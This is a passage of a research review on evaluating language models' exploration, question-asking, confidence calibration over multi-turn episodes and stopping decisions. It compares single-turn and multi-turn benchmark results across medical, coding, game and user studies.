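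In the benchmark's Twenty Questions task, the model answers the questions instead of asking them. Gemini 2.0 Pro kept its answers consistent in 95.5% of those games but scored 32.2% on Circuit Decoding. A model can therefore track a conversation well and still have difficulty investigating something unknown.

Transcripts from Movie Recommendation contain clear examples of poor questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tested whether the user cared about soundtracks by comparing two films that both scored high for them, so the answer couldn't show whether soundtracks mattered. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro usually compared films that differed only in the feature being tested.

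Badola and colleagues also had one model ask the questions and another make the recommendation. The score was 75.2% when Gemini 2.5 Pro asked and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended, and 75.7% with the roles reversed. Replacing Flash with Pro in either role brought nearly the same improvement, so good questions seem to have helped just as much as a strong final step. Badola and colleagues, however, emphasise how much a strong model can achieve in the final step.

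A program can estimate how good each question is in this task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes an agent that considers all 190 possible pairs of films before each question. It draws 64 plausible sets of preferences from its current beliefs, uses them to estimate each pair's expected information gain, and asks about the pair with the highest estimate. A tester could use the same estimates to score a model's questions without waiting for the final recommendation.

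This is much harder for the situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues, because nobody can list every possible explanation of an odd story. But raising the limit on rounds gives some indication of whether a model's questions are useful. When the limit rose from 5 to 20, Gemini-3-flash went from solving 8 of the 46 puzzles to solving 14, and DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 2 to 7. Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max hardly improved, possibly because they asked poor questions or failed to combine the answers.

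Yue and colleagues also tested models on 52 hard mathematics problems, again with 20 rounds. The models could ask a judge whether an intermediate claim was correct. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% of the problems, GPT-5-mini 73.1% and Kimi-k2 34.6%. The judge had the full solution, so these scores reflect substantial help as well as the models' own ability.

The games of Fan and colleagues come closer to separating questions from reasoning, because in one condition the models received the answers to all possible queries at the start:

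| Model | Success, choosing its own queries | Average turns in successful games | Success with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 | 70.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 13.6 | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 10.1 | 46.3% |

Gemini and Claude solved almost the same share of games, but Claude needed nearly twice as many turns. This suggests that Gemini asked better questions, although the two models may have solved different games.

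Having all the evidence made little difference to models' success in Fan and colleagues' games, so most failures probably weren't due to missing evidence, although a long list of answers may cause its own difficulties. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) treats a model's score with full information as an upper limit on its score when it has to ask. This limit doesn't always hold in practice, since two of the four models in Fan and colleagues' games did slightly worse with full information.

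Many failures had nothing to do with uncertainty. Gemini lost 316 games by writing a query or answer in the wrong format. If that count covers all 2,370 versions of the games, it accounts for about half of Gemini's failures.

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) measured how much information more recent models get per question. One copy of a model asks yes/no questions to identify a document from a set of 4 to 1,024, and another copy, which knows the document, answers. Across six models, with 68 games each, those that got more information per question won more often (a correlation of 0.88). The models almost never named a document that their own evidence had ruled out.

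However, Potash estimated the information from the balance of yes and no answers, so a bad answerer can make good questions look uninformative. The weakest model, Claude Opus 5, won 28 games, while the others won 45 to 56. Potash examined 34 of its wrong answers, and 32 were a false "No" about something in the document's first sentence. Its low score may therefore be due more to its answers than to its questions.

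### Judging confidence over a whole episode

Testers usually measure a model's confidence in one answer. An agent that books a flight may take ten steps, and its confidence in each step doesn't translate simply into confidence in the booking. If the agent is 95% sure of each step, its average and minimum confidence are both 95%, but the chance that the whole booking is right can be much lower because each step is another chance to make an error.

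In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) examined which single-answer methods carry over to whole episodes. They had five small or mid-sized models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3) use software tools on four sets of tasks. One set, BFCL-v4, covers general tool use, and the other three simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

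Bouchard and Chauhan scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful episode gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. A method that does no better than chance scores 0.5. They compared three kinds of method. The first uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its actions. The second has the model judge the finished transcript. The third runs the task three more times and measures how much the runs agree.

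| Source of confidence | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Another model's judgement that runs had the same outcome | Three runs and three model calls | 0.69 |

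These averages overstate performance in practice, because they use whichever variant worked best for each model and set of tasks. A developer would have to choose the variant in advance.

The choice of which turns to use matters most for measures based on word probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, one such measure had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. An AUROC of 0.23 means that failed episodes usually looked more certain than successful ones. Of 240 combinations of measure, model and task set, 91 scored below 0.5, which is chance level.

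Self-assessment carried over better, but unevenly. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether it had succeeded, its AUROC was 0.82 on BFCL-v4 and 0.23 on the airline tasks. The airline figure is uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, and the less common outcome, whether success or failure, occurred in just 10 of them.

Agreement between final messages is the closest equivalent to comparing several answers to one question, and it was the weakest method on average. An agent can report that it has changed a booking whether or not it did, so agreement between its actions is more informative. But repeated runs can agree on a failure. On the telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and the AUROC for agreement between outcomes fell to 0.34.

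Confidence scores can have a good AUROC, meaning they are in roughly the right order, and still be far too high. In self-assessments, the average gap between confidence and success rate ranged from 5 to 56 percentage points.

Bouchard and Chauhan calculated all these scores after the model had taken its last action. The scores can help a developer decide which results to check, but the researchers didn't test whether a model could use them to change its approach during a task.

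### Stopping in time

Sometimes a model needs to recognize partway through a task that another step isn't worth the risk. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied this with Minesweeper. The player reveals squares on a grid, and each safe square shows how many mines are next to it. Revealing a mine ends the game, and no move can be undone.

The study distinguishes three outcomes. Revealing every safe square is a success and earns a reward of 1. Revealing a mine is an error and earns 0. Running out of turns without revealing a mine is a *fallback* and earns *c*, a value between 0 and 1.

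Suppose a player on the last turn can reveal a risky square, which wins the game with probability *p* and otherwise hits a mine. If a win scores 1 and a mine scores 0, the gamble scores *p* on average. Playing safe scores *c*, so the player should gamble only if *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0, even a 5% chance is worth taking. Training that rewards only success therefore teaches a model to guess when it is stuck.

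The obvious remedy is to train the model to maximise its average reward with *c* above 0. But once a model almost always falls back, this kind of training produces hardly any pressure to change, and the model can get stuck there. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

A model that always falls back still has an incentive to solve the task, because the logarithm of its success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

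They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles that take 8 moves and tested it on 500 harder ones with a limit of 12 turns:

| Training | *c* | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| New method | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| New method | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| New method | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Standard method | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

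In the last row, the model produced by the standard method never hit a mine because it never tried to finish, so an error rate alone is a poor measure of stopping.

With *c* = 0.5, the new method reduced errors by almost two thirds and raised the success rate by 10 points. Arora and colleagues suspect that caution leads the model to safer positions, from which it can finish the puzzle more easily. The 10-point gain is too large to be due to the choice of test puzzles. But Arora and colleagues report only one result per setting, and there was no gain at *c* = 0.25, so another training run might give a different figure.

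The timing of the errors fits the training rewards. The model trained only on success hit mines much more often in the second half of the game, when a safe move that didn't finish the puzzle earned no reward. The model trained with *c* = 0.5 kept playing cautiously until the end of the game.

A model gathering evidence can make one move too many, as in Minesweeper, but it can also stop too early. To avoid stopping early, it has to recognise which evidence it needs. Fan and colleagues gave models all the evidence in a game, asked them to remove whatever was unnecessary, and then had them solve the game with the rest. The models removed 62% to 83% of the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 71% to 49%, and DeepSeek 3.2's fell from 42% to 18%.

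This may be partly because the task is misleading. If two observations establish the same fact, either one can be removed without losing the fact, but not both. Even so, a model that misjudges what its conclusion depends on is likely to stop searching too early or too late.

A tester can also decide for the model when to stop. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of information search, a model sends up to 10 queries per step for up to 10 steps. The search ends earlier if a separately calibrated stopping rule indicates that the model has found enough. Such a rule may be useful in practice, but the resulting score is weaker evidence of how well the model itself judges when to stop.

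### Whether calibration on single questions predicts any of this

None of these studies compared a model's calibration on single questions with how well the same model revised its beliefs, chose questions or stopped in time. Bouchard and Chauhan come closest. They tested whether methods carry over to episodes, but not whether the models best calibrated on single questions are also best calibrated on episodes.

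There is good reason not to expect a close link between calibration and belief revision. Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five rounds. If it had stated 37% confidence each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated despite learning nothing from the four additional rounds. Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a model asks good questions or explores well in a bandit problem.

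Calibration should matter more for stopping, because a player who compares *p* with *c* needs a good estimate of *p*. With *c* = 0.5, a model that estimates its chance at 70% when the true chance is 40% will gamble when it should play safe.

Arora and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to answer "I don't know" to mathematics problems. On a set of competition problems, its most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This caution carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine. However, all of these tests were single-turn, and the model that played Minesweeper was trained separately. Having the mathematics model play the game would have shown whether learning when not to answer also helps a model decide when to stop.

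## Comparisons of the same material asked once and over many turns

The most direct way to test whether single-turn scores are misleading is to give the same model the same material in both formats. However, it is hard to change only the format. Turning an exam question into a conversation usually means withholding some facts, spreading the rest over several messages and removing the answer choices. If a person takes part, the final answer may be theirs instead of the model's. Each of these changes can lower the score, but only some of them involve exploration.

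### The effect of answer options alone

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) changed only the answer format. Five leading models of early 2026 answered the same items twice, once with listed options and once as open questions. Three sets of items tested safety: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), social bias (a test called BBQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The other two sets, MMLU and questions about AI facts, served as controls.

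| Items | Safe or correct, with options | Safe or correct, open answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

One control stayed flat and the other fell, so the increase probably did not come from more generous marking of open answers overall, though the marking could still be generous on bias in particular. The format also affected comparisons between models, whose BBQ scores were 8.4 points apart with answer options and less than 2.5 points apart without them.

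None of this involves interaction, since the model gets one message and no further evidence in either format. But a researcher can easily mistake an effect of answer format for an effect of interaction. The study began as a test of harnesses, and one that split each task among several copies of a model seemed to lower safety scores by 7.3 points. This harness usually dropped the answer options when it passed the questions on, and a version that kept them recovered 40% to 89% of the loss.

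### Exam cases turned into consultations

Most of the paired studies are in medicine, where licensing exams supply thousands of written cases with a known diagnosis. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. In its method, CRAFT-MD, one language model plays the patient and answers from the written case. The model under test asks questions until it is confident of a diagnosis.

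They also ran two intermediate versions. In one, the model got only the patient's opening description and couldn't ask anything. In the other, it got a summary of its own conversation, written as a single paragraph like an exam case. GPT-4's accuracy was:

| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A summary of its own conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
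| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy was 19.3 points lower in the conversation than with the full case. It was still 15.1 points lower with the summary, which presents everything GPT-4 had found out in the form it handles best. Missing facts therefore caused about 15 of the 19 points lost, and having facts scattered over many messages caused about 4. Without options, missing facts account for almost the whole loss.

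Asking questions raised GPT-4's score by 10.7 points with answer options and 13.1 without, compared with the opening description alone. A smaller model, Mistral-v2-7b, did slightly worse after asking questions (42.6%) than with the opening description alone (44.8%). It scored 51.3% when given a summary of the same conversation, so it had collected useful facts but couldn't combine them without the summary.

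Missing evidence also held models back in AdaExploreBench, but it made little difference in the query games of Fan and colleagues.

Removing the answer options from the full written case lowered GPT-4's score by 33.4 points, much more than switching to a conversation did. The conversation accounts for only about 20 of the 55.6 points between the ordinary exam score (82.0%) and the open-ended consultation score (26.4%), so comparing those two scores alone would overstate the effect of interaction.

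*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) also turns MedQA cases into consultations. The model has up to 20 exchanges to question a simulated patient and order tests, and then names a diagnosis without being given options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.1% of the cases right, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. The headline comparison, in which accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of the original MedQA score, has the same problem, because part of the fall is due to the missing options.

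In one experiment, Schmidgall and colleagues changed only the number of exchanges allowed. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 cut GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%, probably because it had to decide with too little information. Raising the limit to 30 also lowered accuracy slightly, and they suspect this was because the longer history was harder to process.

*MediQ* (2024) similarly found that Llama 3 and GPT-4 had trouble collecting the rest of a case when given only part of it at the start. A system that estimated its own confidence more accurately did considerably better.

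### Facts that the patient doesn't have

A model can't get a blood test result from a patient who doesn't know it. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, adapted CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery, where scans and examinations matter a great deal and some patients are unconscious. They added a second source that supplies such findings on request. GPT-4o tried 218 text-based questions five times in each conversational format:

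| What GPT-4o had access to | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| The patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| The patient and the test findings | 67.4% | 61.8% |

Without answer options, talking only to the patient lowered accuracy by 48.1 points, and access to objective findings restored 31.5 of them. Much of the original drop therefore came from the lack of access to findings, which every hospital has. But GPT-4o also requested objective findings in only about a third of cases in the patient-only version, although 73.1% of the questions contained them.

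Answer options also seem to affect how a model gathers evidence. In patient-only conversations, GPT-4o exchanged an average of 16.7 messages when it had a list of possible diagnoses and 23.6 when it didn't. A list narrows the possibilities before the model asks its first question, so a consultation with options tests less of the model's ability to search for a diagnosis than one without them.

Sangwon and colleagues had ten trainee neurosurgeons use the same system. The trainees were right in 70.0% of the open-answer conversations, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o, and needed fewer turns. Each trainee saw only eight questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When given answer options, the trainees and GPT-4o did about equally well.

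GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in these paired studies are about as old or older. The leading models of late 2026 may ask much better questions, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how they would perform.

### The same instruction in instalments

The best-known comparison outside medicine is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split each of 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks into pieces. One is a school mathematics problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages give the building rate, the target and the melting rate.

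Each of 15 models got every instruction in three forms: whole, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and piece by piece from a simulated user. The list is there to check whether splitting and rewording the instruction had done any damage. Each model tried each form ten times. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one list | Piece by piece |
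|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describe a table in words | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Solve a mathematics problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarise documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, the models kept 95% of their original score with the list and 61% with the piece-by-piece version, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The multi-turn version even gave the models extra chances, because a conversation ended as soon as one of their answers was correct.

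The models scored lower mostly because they became less consistent. They could often still solve a problem, but were much less likely to solve it on every attempt. Laban and colleagues defined a model's *aptitude* as its 90th-percentile score over the ten attempts at an instruction, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Giving the instruction in pieces over several turns, instead of all at once, lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%.

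In the transcripts, models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on that first attempt, which may explain why they scored lower when they received the instruction piece by piece. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the whole instruction, 90.9 with the list and 59.1 piece by piece. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, its score rose to 76.6. That message contained the same facts as the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points was probably due to the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistaken attempts.

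This experiment measures how models handle facts that arrive late, but hardly measures exploration. A model's question could influence which piece came next, but the user would eventually reveal every piece even if the model never asked. The models also weren't told that the first message was incomplete. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, and report a method that reduces the drop considerably across several models. Even so, nobody can answer the opening question about Jay without more facts, and a model that recognised this would have asked for them.

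### The same number of words over more turns

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) lets the models decide how to divide the facts among the turns, whereas the user decided this in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Two copies of a model each hold private information and have to solve a task together. In one game, one player sees a photograph and the other has to pick it out of six. Each player can send 128 tokens in total, and the researchers vary only the number of turns. With two turns, one player sends a single message and the other answers. With 16 turns, each message can have at most 16 tokens.

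More turns shouldn't hurt an ideal pair, because the players can always send the long message in pieces. They should often help, because a player who hears "a yellow-headed bird" can ask about the feature that separates the two remaining birds. A good series of questions has the same advantage over a fixed list.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each of five games with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In most cases, extra turns brought no improvement:

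- **Picking an image.** All models got worse as the number of turns grew, in both the photograph game and a similar one with geometric shapes. They tended to stop too early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than 4 of its 16 turns on average in the photograph game.
- **Answering a question about two images.** Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16 when it could reason privately, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% when it couldn't. Conversation may partly replace private reasoning.
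- **Deciding which of two chess positions came first.** Gemini models without private reasoning improved somewhat with more turns. Several other models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.
- **Finding the one person listed in both players' databases.** Scores rose a lot, but mainly because more turns allow more guesses. With 16 turns, a simple program that proposed a random person each time beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

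One weakness of the design is that players had to divide their tokens equally between turns, so they couldn't send one long description followed by a few short questions. Cutting a description into 16-token pieces is possible but awkward, and a model may not do it. People succeeded at a similar photograph task 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 words per conversation between them. The comparison is rough, because they had more pictures to choose from but spoke freely and had no limit on turns.

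Newer Gemini Flash models showed the same trends. In these games, the two-turn score would therefore have been a reasonable forecast of the 16-turn score, because the models made so little use of the extra turns. The forecast would fail for a model that learned to use them.

### When a person does the asking

In everyday use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave online workers 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The workers could discuss each question with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B before choosing an answer. The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question.

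When a model working alone could answer only with a letter, its accuracy differed from that of users working with it by an average of 21 percentage points. When it could answer in free text, the average difference fell to 10 points. The answer format therefore accounted for about half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and real use.

Users also narrowed the gap between the two models. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but users with GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than users with Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o lost accuracy because users often left out details that the benchmark question includes. Users left out details with Llama too, but they made up for it by sometimes catching its mistakes. Users with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%.

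A model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted users' accuracy on it, with a correlation of about 0.45. If the two had differed only by chance, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user repeating the question and accepting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at failed conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of the failures weren't simply users ignoring a correct answer.

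Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in a randomised medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or familiar websites.

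| Who assessed the case | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full description, so some facts hadn't reached them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began without information that a doctor would have asked for, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

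The second loss was larger. Participants often left out a correct condition the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right, so users had to choose among them without medical training. Because this failure involves both the person and the model, it is weak evidence of whether the model could explore on its own.

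Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. Their scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Results from simulated users also predicted those of real users poorly. The study took place in autumn 2024, so newer models may ask for missing symptoms more often or give clearer advice.

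### When extra turns raise the score

One-shot tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues gave models 55 programming tasks, each with a list of requirements. After the first attempt, an "interviewer" model that had a reference solution gave hints about what was wrong. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, the models met these shares of the requirements:

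| Model | First attempt | After hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% |

With hints, o4-mini rose from third place to first. The hints helped most with data and setup problems, such as not knowing where to find a dataset. A model that fails for this reason in a one-shot test may still be able to write the rest of the program. GPT-4.1-mini got worse with hints, apparently because it handled repeated revisions badly. Scores varied widely between tasks, so small differences mean little. The hints also gave the models information they lacked on the first attempt, so the content was not quite the same in both conditions.

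### The case that static benchmarks are enough

A defender of static benchmarks can accept every drop in score described above and still argue that the cheaper test is usually enough, because someone choosing between models needs to know which is better more than they need exact scores. If the models that do best on exam questions also do best in consultations, there is little reason to run the consultations.

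There is good evidence that single-turn tests can predict how models compare on multi-turn ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying measures of ability account for most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks. With these measures, they could accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simpler, non-agent tests. The four models in the CRAFT-MD study also ranked in the same order on written cases and in conversations when they had answer options. Single-turn questions would also have predicted the ranking of models in Guiomar and colleagues' button game almost correctly.

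Static tests also have practical advantages. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 simulated consultations take two to three days, plus about 15 hours of expert checking, and that using people instead would take over 1,000 hours. For the same money, a tester can ask many more fixed questions and get a more precise score. Written cases also avoid the errors that occur when a simulated patient lacks the test results.

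*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the idea of a common ability furthest. It places models and benchmarks of many kinds on a single scale, with a formula that predicts a model's score on a test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Turning an exam into a consultation might simply raise *D*. With α = 1, raising *D* from 0 to 2 would lower the score of a model with *C* = 1 from 73% to 27%, and that of a model with *C* = 3 from 95% to 73%. The stronger model would still score higher.

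A high correlation between two tests is therefore compatible with a large drop for every model. The scores in this table are invented:

| Model (invented) | Exam | Consultation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| B | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| C | 70% | 38% | 32 |
| D | 88% | 60% | 28 |
| E | 90% | 52% | 38 |
| F | 92% | 55% | 37 |

Across the six models, exam and consultation scores have a correlation of 0.98, although every model scores at least 28 points lower in the consultation. Correlation measures whether models that are above average on one test are also above average on the other, so subtracting 30 points from every consultation score would not change it. The correlation is high mostly because of the wide gap between weak models like A and strong ones like F. Among the top three, the model with the lowest exam score does best in the consultation.

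The results of Laban and colleagues follow this pattern closely. The average score on the five tasks that all 15 models attempted fell from 74 when models received the whole instruction at once to 44 when they received it piece by piece, yet the correlation between each model's two averages is 0.98. A straight line fitted to these averages predicts a model's multi-turn score with a typical error of only about 2 points, so the single-turn tests would have been enough for a broad comparison of those models.

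A buyer who needed a model to call software tools over many turns would have learned almost nothing from the single-turn scores, because the top models were close together. Nine of the models scored between 94 and 99 when they had the whole instruction at once, but between 33 and 72 when they received it piece by piece. Command A, a model from Cohere, fell from 98.5 to 72.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

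*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found a similar reversal at the top. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tests with checkable answers, such as multiple choice, but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. The two groups of tests differ in content as well as format, and language models marked the open answers, so this is weaker evidence than a paired comparison. In AgentClinic, where the cases came from the same exam as MedQA's questions, MedQA scores only weakly predicted which of seven models would diagnose best.

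The correlation also doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same skill. Newer and larger language models tend to improve at many things at once, so exam knowledge and exploration can rise together without one depending on the other. Training aimed at only one of them can improve it without improving the other. For example, rewarding Qwen3-4B for completing tasks made it far more successful in text worlds but less thorough at exploring them.

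Some decisions depend on a model's score, whatever its rank. A health service considering a chatbot needs to know how often patients will reach the right conclusion with it, and a model could rank first on every exam and still leave most of its users with the wrong answer. The straight line through Laban and colleagues' results is accurate, but it could be fitted only because they had already run the multi-turn test on all 15 models.

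## Experiments that change the model or its memory

A model may explore badly for several reasons, and its score doesn't show which one applies. It may be unable to pick out a useful exploratory action, even when asked. It may have this skill but not use it when it acts. Or it may lose track of what it has already tried.

Researchers can test these explanations by changing one thing and running the same game again. If a model lacks the skill, it should improve when a program does the calculations for it, or when it trains on a good player's choices. If it has the skill but doesn't use it, it should sometimes name the right action and then take another. If it loses track of the game, giving it better records should be enough to fix the problem.

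### Three failures in Gemma 2

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played 50-round bandit games with coloured buttons as arms, and the study measured three kinds of failure.

*Greediness* means favouring the best of the few arms tried so far. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after about the tenth round, although trying each arm once would have taken only ten of the 50 rounds. Without written reasoning, models of all sizes tried about 25% of the arms.

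*Frequency bias* means repeating whichever action appears most often in the history, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues generated histories by random play, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and asked the models for the next action. The smallest model chose the repeated action 96% of the time and the largest 14%. The largest model mostly chose the action with the best results so far, a tendency called greediness.

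The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between stating the right action and taking it. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each arm's total and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of rounds. In those rounds, it chose that arm only 21% of the time. It chose the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time, even though it had calculated the highest total for an untried arm. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

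### Rewarding the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its reasoning and chose an arm, and training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Regret fell for both models, but the three failures changed by different amounts:

- **Greediness.** The smallest model's share of arms tried rose by 12 percentage points, to about half. It had fallen during the first third of training.
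- **Frequency bias.** With ten or fewer repetitions in the history, the smallest model chose the most frequent arm 35% of the time, down from 70%. With many repetitions, the bias remained strong.
- **Knowing-doing gap.** Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed it. However, they measured the gap in the largest model and trained the other two, and their main results give no rate after training.

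Two simple changes were more revealing. When a program made the largest model try every arm once at the start, the model came close to UCB's regret. It could evidently use the results once it had them, so its main problem was collecting them. Adding a 1-point bonus during training each time the model tried a new arm raised the smallest model's share of arms tried from 50% to 70%, which suggests that the ordinary reward had given it too little incentive to explore.

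Without reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that could reason. With twice the usual reasoning limit, the trained 2-billion-parameter model did as well as the trained 9-billion-parameter one.

### Stating the problem and handling it badly

The gap between what a model states and what it does varies across models. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar UCB test with three arms on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of rounds, and when it did, it chose the right arm 41.6% of the time. Most of its failures were therefore in the reasoning, before it chose an arm. A version trained to read research papers efficiently did slightly better, at 16.5% and 50.3%.

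Longer reasoning may close much of the gap between judgement and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an outside tool with whether they called one. It took the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all needed a tool, the difference was 42.6 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version trained to reason at length. Because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out in this measure, a difference near zero doesn't prove that the second model's actions always followed its judgements.

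Newer models can still identify a problem and handle it badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), models managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions changed, including port congestion and a supplier's health. Each week, the model read noisy reports, wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. A score of 0 means the model's costs matched those of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and a score of 1 means they matched those of a program that calculates probabilities from the same reports.

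| Model | Hidden problems named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

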